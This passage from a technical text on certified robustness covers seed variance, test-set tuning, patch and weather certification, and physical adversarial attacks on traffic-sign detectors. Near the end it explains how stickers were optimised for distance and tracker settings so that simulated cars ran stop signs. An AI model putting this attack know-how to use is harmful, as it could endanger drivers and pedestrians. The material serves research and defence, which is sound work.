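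On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half of the pictures also did well on the other, so the differences between them were real. The correlations for Mars frost were much weaker, and Le and Cao conclude that choosing the best seed may not give a better network for new pictures. But there was little lasting difference between the Mars networks. If all ten had the same true certified share of 62%, choosing 100 pictures at random could alone produce a spread of up to 4.9 points, and the observed spread at ε = 0.0006 was 5.9 points. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.311 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

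### Are published gains just lucky seeds?

Le and Cao compared their spreads with the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, taking the largest gain from each paper. These gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao call such results "likely unconvincing" because the largest standard deviations, 28.9 and 11.8 points, both exceed 9.85.

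This does not follow from their experiment. The eleven papers are about methods designed for certified robustness, whereas Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does not reward a network for keeping its answer stable throughout a neighbourhood. Two seeds can therefore produce networks with the same accuracy but very different stability. With a method that trains for stability, the results may vary less between seeds. The Mars frost figure of 11.8 points is also the largest of six. The other five are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, less than the gains in five of the eleven papers.

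The relevant comparison is with the spread across seeds in robustly trained networks, which several papers have measured. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports results from ten seeds for networks trained with interval bounds and tested at ε = 0.3. On MNIST, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was 2.45 points for a fully connected network and 0.56 for a convolutional one. On FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the figures were 1.82 and 0.86.

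Mao and colleagues ran three seeds for each of six certified training methods on five benchmarks, and the thirty standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.68 points. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.29 points for CC-IBP, a method closely related to MTL-IBP, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarial training can be similarly stable. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, accuracy under attack varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeds.

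Three seeds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. But all thirty of Mao and colleagues' estimates are small, which would be very unlikely if spreads of ten or twenty points were common for these methods.

*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a paper on fluid dynamics, counts a difference between two methods as significant only if it is more than twice the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of runs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% certified accuracy and interval training 55.32%. The difference of 8.7 points exceeds the threshold of 1.1. At 8/255, five of the six methods averaged between 34.89% and 35.32%, and none of the differences among them is significant by this rule. The fluid dynamics paper also notes that three seeds can rule out a large effect but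 not a small one.

Gains of two to ten points would therefore usually be convincing for methods with spreads like these. However, several of the eleven papers use randomized smoothing or limit the network's rate of change, and the measurements above do not cover such methods. Le and Cao are right that papers should report the spread, and doing so is feasible. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reported means and standard deviations over five repeats for its main network.

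### What five seeds tell a buyer

Suppose a supplier trains five networks with different seeds and reports certified accuracies of 70.8%, 70.6%, 71.5%, 70.9% and 69.9%. These are real results for the fully connected MNIST network in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. The mean is 70.74%, and the sample standard deviation is

s = √( [(70.8 − 70.74)² + … + (69.9 − 70.74)²] / (5 − 1) ) = 0.58 points

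The formula divides by 4 instead of 5 because the five runs are only a sample of what the method can produce. With three runs, dividing by 3 instead of 2 would make the spread look 18% smaller.

If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the method's average is

70.74 ± 2.78 × 0.58/√5, or 70.0% to 71.5%

Someone buying a single network needs a wider range, because that network will itself differ from the average:

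70.74 ± 2.78 × 0.58 × √(1 + 1/5), or 69.0% to 72.5%

The experiment included five other seeds. One had been used for tuning, so its result of 74% is not a fair test. The other four gave 72.7%, 72.2%, 65% and 69%. Two of these are outside the buyer's range, one of them by four points. The first five results happened to be close together, with no sign that a run could score as low as 65%.

A buyer can avoid assuming a normal distribution by counting successes. If n independent runs all reach the promised level, the buyer can be 95% confident that the failure probability β is no more than

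1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 63% for three runs, 45% for five and 26% for ten. Supporting a claim of β = 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. If the runs are very expensive, the supplier may have to make a weaker claim.

Even 59 seeds would test only the effect of random choices during training, not of which examples happened to be in the training set. To measure the second effect, a developer would have to collect several separate training sets, or at least train on different parts of a large one.

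Intervals computed across seeds also leave out the uncertainty from the test pictures. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) makes this point about its own detector, which it tested with four seeds on 31 photographs. It adds that even if one method beats another with all four seeds, a two-sided sign test cannot reach the usual 5% significance level, because the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The test needs at least six seeds to reach that level, and if all six agree, the p-value is 3.1%.

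### Comparing whole trade-offs

A method's scores depend on which setting its developers report. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, one SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 57.23% ordinary accuracy and 33.47% certified accuracy. Another, trained with a larger box, has 51.95% and 35.01%. The second network would look better in a paper that reports only certified accuracy, although it misclassifies about 5 more of every 100 ordinary pictures.

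Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both ordinary and certified accuracy, and better on at least one. The front consists of the settings that no other setting dominates, and a developer can choose among them according to the accuracy the application needs.

They searched for each method's front by Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. Each search varied the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the ε used in training, the strength of the attack and the method's own trade-off parameter together. They ran three searches of 100 trials for every method and benchmark, then merged the results. Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so during the search they measured certified accuracy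 with fast, incomplete verifiers. They later ran α,β-CROWN on the best settings, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

The table compares Mao and colleagues' published results with settings from the new fronts. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy. All the results are for the same network design.

| Benchmark | Method | Mao and colleagues' result | Setting from the new front |
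|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval bounds | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval bounds | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
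| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Interval bounds | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

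Some of the progress credited to newer methods came from poor tuning of the older ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better tuning reduces MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP from 7.3 points to 3.6 in certified accuracy and from 11.2 points to 3.5 in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, interval training, which dates from 2018, certifies as many pictures as MTL-IBP, though its ordinary accuracy is about three points lower. On TinyImageNet, better tuning increases MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy from 5.6 points to 8.5.

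No method leads in every setting. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR leads in ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP leads in certified accuracy. Their difference in certified accuracy is about three points on TinyImageNet, but only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which is too small to matter. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues find that the two older methods are strongest at high ordinary accuracy and the two newer methods at high certified accuracy, with modest differences throughout.

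These rankings are also uncertain. At 2/255, the quick measure used to guide the search predicted MTL-IBP's final certified accuracy poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.33 across ten settings, so the search may have missed better settings. It also trained each setting only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three seeds, the standard deviation reached about 0.5 points, and some settings were no longer on the front. They count a difference from earlier results as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points. This rule is lenient because, if two equally good methods both had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, single runs of each would differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time.

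Repeating runs takes a lot of computing time, but shorter verification could offset some of it. Verifying the MTL-IBP candidates for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per picture reduced this to 208 hours and left the front unchanged.

### Tuning on the test pictures

A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score will usually overestimate how good that setting is. Suppose 300 settings are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The one with the highest score will score about 0.9 points too high on average. In a real search the effect is usually smaller, because many settings are too poor to get the top score by chance.

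Kaulen and colleagues say that tuning on the test set seems common in certified training, and they did it themselves to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. The figures in the table above therefore share this flaw. To measure its effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training pictures set aside for tuning, and used the test pictures only for the final evaluation. The fronts from test-set tuning dominated the new ones completely at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new pictures.

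The size of the overestimate is less clear. If the networks in the repeated searches learned from only the remaining 80% of the training pictures, the smaller training set would also have weakened them. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* describes a test that avoids this problem by selecting the trade-off parameter on held-out pictures, then retraining on the full training set. At 2/255, CC-IBP reached 63.70% certified accuracy in this test, compared with 63.78% in the paper's main results. But the other settings were unchanged, so the test could detect only part of the inflation.

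Tuning can also favour a particular seed. The main MNIST results for interval training in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* come from the best of ten seeds, which did best because the settings had been tuned on it. The fully connected network scored 74% with that seed, against a mean of 70.7%. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, the headline certified accuracy is higher than the three-seed mean in 23 of 30 cases, which would be very unlikely if the headline runs were typical. The excess is never more than 0.7 points, but at 8/255 it changes which method ranks first. MTL-IBP has the best headline figure, while STAPS, which combines SABR with another technique, has the best mean.

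### A checklist for claims about methods

A reader can put these questions to any paper that claims a training method is robust, or more robust than another:

1. How many networks did the researchers train with the final settings? A single run supports a claim about one network only.
2. Do they report every run, or at least the worst one? A buyer may receive the worst network.
3. Did anything vary besides the seed? A claim that covers retraining on new road data needs runs on different training sets.
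4. Which pictures determined the settings, the stopping point and the choice of seed? If the test pictures did, the researchers should report a new score on pictures they have not used.
5. Is the gain more than twice the standard deviation of these particular methods at this ε? A spread from ordinarily trained networks is the wrong yardstick.
6. Did the older method get as much tuning as the new one, and did both face the same verifier with the same time limit? On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuning alone gave CROWN-IBP almost four more points of certified accuracy.
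7. Does the paper show the whole trade-off? If it reports only one setting per method, the reader should check whether the method with the higher certified accuracy has lost ordinary accuracy to get it.
8. How many test pictures are there, and do they resemble what the network will see in use? More seeds cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative test set.

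## Certifying the changes that happen on roads

A certificate for the ε-neighbourhood does not cover a sticker, a tilted camera or thick fog, because each of these can change some pixel values by far more than ε. But nothing in the definition of robustness requires a box. If S(x) is any perturbation set for a picture x, a network f is robust at x against that set when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

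Li and colleagues note that researchers can extend the proof methods for the box to other perturbation sets. The hard part is describing S(x) in a form that a verifier can handle. If the description leaves out an attack, the proof does not cover it. If it includes many pictures that could never occur, the proof may fail for a network that is safe in practice.

### Stickers: voting over strips of the picture

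The usual model of a sticker is a patch, a small square in which the attacker can set every pixel to any value. The patch can be anywhere in the picture, but the pixels outside it don't change. This covers any ink, lighting or design the sticker might have, so none of them has to be modeled separately.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, certify pictures against patches by classifying narrow bands of each picture. For example, a picture 32 pixels wide has 32 bands that are 4 columns wide, one starting at each column, and bands that run past the right edge continue at the left. The network classifies each band with the rest of the picture blanked out. Each result counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

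A patch 5 columns wide can touch only bands that start in one of 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 columns, so it can change at most 8 votes. Each change can move one vote from the winner to a rival, which reduces the lead by 2, so the patch can reduce the lead by at most 16. If "stop" leads by 20 votes, 26 to 6, it still wins by at least 18 to 14 after the attack. If it leads by only 12, 22 to 10, the attacker might turn the result into 14 to 18. For a patch m columns wide and bands s columns wide, any lead above 2(m + s − 1) is safe.

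This resembles randomized smoothing, but the program can try all 32 bands instead of drawing a random sample, so the guarantee is certain. Keeping the visible pixels together also makes them less likely to include an attacked one. In an 8 × 8 picture with a 3 × 3 patch, four pixels chosen separately include an attacked pixel about 46% of the time, while a 2 × 2 block does so only 25% of the time.

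The drawback is that the network processes only a small part of the picture at a time. With 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of test pictures and classified 83.8% of unaltered ones correctly. An earlier method based on interval bounds certified 30.3% and classified 47.8% correctly. On ImageNet, with a patch covering about 2% of the picture, certified accuracy was only 13.9%.

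### Stickers: hiding parts of the picture

Masking defences cover a small part of the picture and leave the rest visible. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser, a masking defence from 2022, to 43 classes of German traffic sign. For a 5 × 5 pixel patch on a 32 × 32 pixel picture, they used 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is.

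The program classifies the picture under each of 36 masks. If all the answers are the same, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority, adds every other mask in turn, and classifies the picture again each time. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, the program returns it. If none does, it returns the majority answer.

To certify a picture, the program checks the unaltered version under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks. If the network outputs "stop" all 666 times, no patch of that size can change the final result. Suppose a patch makes the network output "speed limit" under some of the masks. One mask hides the patch completely, and under that mask the network still outputs "stop", whatever second mask the program adds. If "speed limit" is a minority answer, adding the mask that hides the patch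 changes the output back to "stop", so the program rejects "speed limit". It therefore returns "stop" whether that was the majority answer or a minority one.

With ordinary training, this defence certified almost no traffic signs. A mask over the edge of a sign lowered one network's accuracy by about 3%, but each of the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59% of pictures. Signs for limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when their digits are hidden, and the program could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit pictures.

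Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the same masks, favouring masks near the centre. The table shows results with the defence on, for patches that cover 2.4% of the picture.

| Network | Training | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under a patch attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Ordinary | 93.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
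| Small convolutional network | With masks | 93.2% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

ResNet-50 is a standard image network with 23.6 million weights. The attack results are probably too favourable, because the attack targeted the network without its defence and put the patch in a random place. The certified figures do not depend on any attack. They come from 2,000 test pictures, so their margin of error is about two points. Each setting had only one training run, and another seed might give somewhat different results, but both networks gained more than 50 points.

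Training with masks makes the networks rely on cues away from the centre of the sign. If some of those cues are in the background, such as the kind of road where a certain speed limit is common, the networks may be less accurate on other roads.

On a sign 75 cm wide that fills the picture, the certified patch is a square of about 12 cm. The certificate does not cover two stickers of that size at opposite edges, or a poster over the whole sign. Such patch sizes are typical of this research. *CertMask* (2025), for example, tests patches covering 0.4% and 2.4% of the image on CIFAR-10 and 1% to 3% on ImageNet.

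The certificate also requires the unaltered picture, which a car does not have if the sticker is already on the sign. *MRCert* (2026) presents the first masking defence that can certify a correct recovery for pictures that already contain a patch.

### Changes that depend on a few numbers

Brightening a picture adds the same amount, t, to every pixel, so a single number describes the change. For the two-ReLU network used earlier, the picture (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.6 + t, 0.4 + t), and the margin becomes 0.25 + 2t. The answer therefore stays correct up to t = 0.4, where the first value reaches its maximum of 1. The certificate for the box held only up to ε = 0.125 because the box also contains pictures in which the two values move in different directions.

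Rotation is harder, although it too depends on one number. Turning a picture by an angle δ moves the point (i, j), measured from the centre, to

(i cos δ − j sin δ, i sin δ + j cos δ)

As a digit rotates and its edge sweeps across a pixel, the pixel's value can jump from white to black and back. The rotated pictures therefore form a twisting curve in the space of pixel values. A program can enclose this curve in a box by finding each pixel's lowest and highest values, but the box also contains a huge number of pictures that no rotation produces.

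Cutting the range of angles into short pieces makes each box smaller. Ladner and colleagues describe the MetaRoom test in the 2026 verification competition, which uses this kind of box for camera movements around indoor objects. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the test's 100 questions and refuted 6. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees to either side. With angle ranges that small, covering a tilt of 10 degrees would take 20,000 boxes for every picture.

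### Weather and blur as directions in a generative model

Rain and changes of season have no short formula. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use a generative model to describe them. Such a model G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent point, into a picture. Their method, GCERT, looks for a direction v in the space of latent points that changes one feature of the picture, such as the amount of rain. The perturbation set is then

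G(z + t·v) for every t between 0 and a chosen maximum

Ordinary generative models are unsuitable because a step in one latent direction may alter several features at once or change the picture abruptly. GCERT calculates how the picture changes with each latent number and uses this to find perpendicular directions that change features separately. It also retrains the model so that small steps produce small changes.

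The latent points now lie on a straight line, so an exact proof takes much less computation. If the small network's picture moves in a straight line from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.5), the first ReLU switches off halfway and the second stays active. The margin changes at a constant rate between switching points, so its lowest value must be at the start, the halfway point or the end. The margins there are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, so the margin is never below 0.25. A layer of n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, but a straight line meets at most n switching points.

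GCERT joins the generative model to the classifier and follows the line through both. For ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, the amount of computation grows polynomially with their width instead of exponentially. The method handles rotation, blur, weather and artistic style, and can calculate what share of the line keeps its label. For geometric changes, its description of the set is about 60% tighter than the best earlier one.

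The proof holds only for pictures that the generative model can produce. Yuan and colleagues state that GCERT cannot certify a change the model never saw in training. If the training photographs contain no snow-covered signs, a certificate for "weather" does not cover snow. Yuan and colleagues argue that no verification tool covers properties it has not checked, and that users can train the model further on the changes that concern them. That is fair, but anyone can check whether a photograph belongs to the ε-neighbourhood by comparing pixels, whereas it is much harder to find out whether the rain a generative model can produce includes the rain on a particular road.

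The competition includes a test of this kind, which uses handwritten digits that a generative model slants to one side. Several verifiers solved all 72 questions, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8.

### Networks that read signs or estimate distance

The same competition included networks for driving tasks. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | What may change | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
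|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classifiers for German signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel value, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Sign detector | about 100,000 | Two input numbers | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Estimator of the distance to a vehicle, with an image generator | 0.5 to 68 million | The distance and four numbers for the surroundings | 21 | 8 | 12 |

No verifier proved any of the sign classifiers robust on any test picture, even to changes of one brightness step. This is mainly because the networks are not robust, and four-fifths of the questions have a counterexample. The networks are also an unusual type, designed for cheap hardware, in which most weights can only be +1 or −1. Two of them classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, so a network can have high ordinary accuracy on signs and still receive no certificates. The test uses only three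 pictures per network, so it is weak evidence about sign classifiers in general.

A detector needs a slightly different definition of robustness, because it returns many boxes instead of one label. In a test with a small general object detector, robustness meant that at least one box still reported the same object with enough confidence after any permitted change. Proving this shows that no permitted change can hide the object from the detector. α,β-CROWN proved it in 66 of 72 cases, helped by the detector's adversarial training.

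### Networks that steer

Some driving networks turn a camera picture directly into a steering command. Because these networks don't output a class, a certificate has to prove a limit on how far the steering can move when the picture changes.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for four small steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At many points along a route, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun. The perturbation set is the line between the two pictures:

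x(s) = x_clear + s(x_changed − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier, CROWN, cuts this line into 16 pieces and bounds the network's steering on each. The car has 0.67 metres of room on either side of its lane. At 20 miles per hour, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees held for 1.85 seconds would use up that room. A network is certified if the bounds guarantee that its average steering error along the route stays below that angle, even if the strength s differs from one point to the next. On the city road, the check covers every combination of strengths at 133 points and takes a few minutes on one graphics card.

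The researchers also drove each network in the simulator, in the full-strength version of each condition.

| Road | Training conditions | ReLUs | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | 5,152 | Certified, stayed in lane | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane |
| Highway | All four | 15,456 | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |
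| City road | Clear only | 50,944 | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane |
| City road | All four | 101,888 | Not certified, stayed in lane | Not certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |

The verifier certified five of the twelve cases, and in all five the car stayed in its lane, though in low sun on the city road it used all the available room. On the highway, the verifier's results match the car's behavior partly because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds from highway drives. They used the same value for the city road.

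In the two cases where the car stayed in its lane without a certificate, the researchers found patterns of fog and darkness, varying from point to point, that push the average error about 20% over the limit. The missing certificates are therefore not due to loose bounds. No simulated drive would have included these patterns, because the simulator applies fog or darkness at one strength across the whole road.

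Ghalan and colleagues also argue that their method finds failures between the tested conditions. For the city network trained only in clear weather, the average error was 69% of the limit in full-strength fog and 37% in full-strength low sun. At intermediate strengths, it rose to 101% in fog and 187% in low sun. But the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the intermediate results do not explain those drives. The calculation may understate the danger, perhaps because a drifting car sees views that the calculation did not include. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths. A blend of a clear picture and a foggy one may also differ from real thin fog.

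The failed attempts by Ghalan and colleagues show how hard it is to describe weather. A standard formula for fog reproduced the simulator's foggy pictures fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area, yet the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Pairs of real photographs did not work because they came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint as well as weather. Rain in the simulator has a random element that changes over time, which a line between two pictures cannot represent. They conclude that the description of the disturbance, not the verifier, limits formal proof in driving.

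Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to cover more than the pictures close to individual examples. They train a generative model on views from a driving simulator and divide its latent space into regions, such as one for views that call for a left turn. They then use α,β-CROWN to check whether the controller steers left for every picture the model can generate from that region. To cover disturbances, they add pictures with changed brightness, rotation, shifts and motion blur to the training data. This could answer the objection that a car never sees a test picture twice, but the proof again covers only pictures the model can generate, which may differ from what a car's camera records.

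### Written commands and false signs

There is no workable perturbation set for the written signs that Burbano and colleagues used to redirect vehicles. A set that allows a patch to have any content would include these signs, such as one reading "PROCEED ONWARD". But a driving model certified on that set would never change its action in response to a patch, so it would also ignore "ROAD CLOSED".

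The set would therefore have to contain only the commands that a car should disobey. No limit on pixels can separate those from the commands it should obey, as the identical "TURN RIGHT" signs of Chang and colleagues show. The distance between pictures is also an unreliable measure of how much their meanings differ, since "TURN LEFT" and "DO NOT TURN LEFT" share most of their letters but give opposite commands.

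Researchers have tried to build perturbation sets for text alone. In the competition's safeNLP test, a language model converts a sentence and several automatically generated paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The perturbation set is the smallest box that contains these lists, and the verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the whole box the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this in 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may be a point that matches no sentence, and a paraphrase that wasn't generated may lie outside the box. Each proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. A proof for a driving model would have to cover the path from camera to action, and the set would still need to separate legitimate commands from malicious ones.

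Appearing attacks raise the same problem. A detector should report a stop sign for some patches on a picture of an empty road, because one possible patch is an accurate picture of a stop sign. A proof that the detector resists these attacks would therefore have to cover only patches that people do not take for signs, and the only known way to identify those is to ask people.

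## Testing the whole vehicle: altered signs and production cars

A certificate covers a network's answers for pictures close to one particular picture, and researchers also measure the success of most published attacks one picture at a time. But a car gets many chances to read a sign as it approaches. At 25 mph it covers the last 50 metres before a stop sign in about four and a half seconds, during which a camera taking 20 pictures a second records about 90. Fooling the network in one of them achieves little if the car reads the sign correctly in the rest.

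### From a misread frame to a wrong manoeuvre

The detector passes its results to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes two tracker settings. The first is how many frames in a row the detector must find an object in before the tracker follows it, and the second is how many in a row it must miss the object in before the tracker drops it. Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, uses four frames for the first and six for the second. Suppose stickers hide a stop sign from the detector in 60% of frames, independently of one another. Once the tracker is following the sign, the chance that the detector misses it in all of the next six frames is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Under another published setting, the tracker drops an object only after 40 misses in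 a row, or two seconds of video.

A planner then decides whether to stop. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), with hard braking of 6 m/s², this is about 20 metres. Stickers that work only within this distance act too late, and stickers that work only where the detector would miss an ordinary sign anyway have no effect. To make the car run the sign, the attacker has to ensure that the tracker is not following the sign when the car reaches the last point at which it can stop.

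A map that lists the stop sign could make the car stop even if the camera misses it. Maps help less against false signs, because road crews put up temporary signs, so a car can't ignore every sign missing from its map. Other sensors can help with some errors. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, also detects a pedestrian, though they don't consider this a fundamental defence. Lidar is much less useful for checking what is printed on a sign.

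In a car with driver assistance, an attentive driver still sees a stop sign and stops if the dashboard fails to show it. The error becomes dangerous if the driver relies on the display, or if the car adjusts its speed to the signs it reads. A driverless taxi has nobody to notice the mistake, so it has to catch it using its maps, other sensors and planner.

### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a car's movement protects it, because an altered sign fools a detector only from certain distances and angles, and an approaching car passes through many others. A simple majority vote over recent frames should then give the right answer. The researchers fixed printed signs to a real stop sign, drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, and ran the YOLO detector on two frames per second. The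 detector rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one a sports ball, but only for two frames.

Their controlled tests with small printed signs are less convincing. At half a metre, the most effective pattern reduced detection from 65% of photographs to 29%. At 1.5 metres, it reduced detection only from 28% to 27%, but the detector was already missing most of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the pattern had little left to disrupt.

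Ian Goodfellow told Quartz, in *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, a frequent collaborator of his, added that a more sophisticated attacker would design the pattern for several angles. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, soon showed how to do this. An ordinary adversarial picture of a cat, which a network labelled a desktop computer, stopped fooling the network when enlarged by 0.2%. Athalye then optimised the picture over many random sizes, rotations and shifts at once, and the result fooled the network under all of these changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) presents the method. It answered the argument about distance and angle for a classifier given pictures of a cat, but not for a detector used on the road.

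In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* made the sceptics' case more precise. They claimed only that nobody had yet built a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. Two months later, three of the sceptics built one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used videos of cars approaching stop signs to design patterns that fooled Faster R-CNN when added digitally to new videos. They then printed three of the patterns and drove past them. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which changed the sign most drastically, worked better, though the researchers suspect that the tree behind the sign may have helped.

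In the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) described stickers that fooled YOLO. Fuller experiments by Eykholt and colleagues in 2018 showed that a printed object could fool a detector outdoors, but not whether it could fool a real autonomous vehicle.

### Stop signs in a simulated city

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks harder but carefully designed ones still succeed. Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks also change what a car does. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them along a real road from 45 metres away to 4, and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of the approach. They then drove a car in a simulator and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match those rates, while the tracker, planner and controls worked as usual. None of the published attacks they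 tested made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The attacks had looked much stronger when judged by the detector alone. The highest success rate was 71.2%, for the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues against YOLO v2. But this is an average over nine stretches of road, and beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 did not detect the unaltered sign either. By the same average, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

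Wang and colleagues then improved the attacks in two ways. Earlier designers had given large and small images of the sign equal weight when preparing their patterns. But a sign's apparent size, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records far more frames in which the sign is small. The number of frames near size s is proportional to 1/s². Wang and colleagues designed their patterns for this distribution and concentrated on the distances that matter, from the point where the detector can first find the sign to the point where the car can no longer stop.

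The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line, with ten runs for each figure. The attack on YOLO v3 and v5 comes from a 2022 paper by Wei Jia and colleagues.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
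| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The zero violation rates for the original attacks also depend on how hard the car brakes. A car travelling at 35 mph and braking at a gentler 3.4 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop, so it has to detect the sign much earlier. At that braking rate, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. An older attack on pedestrian detection, a T-shirt with a printed pattern, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average in its original form and 82% in its improved form. The zero rates for stop signs under hard braking therefore don't generalise to all attacks on detectors.

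These attackers knew the detector's weights, and the tests used no real car. The random deletions may also make the original attacks look weaker than they are. A tracker drops an object only after several misses in a row, and a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because successive frames look alike.

### Hiding attacks on four production cars

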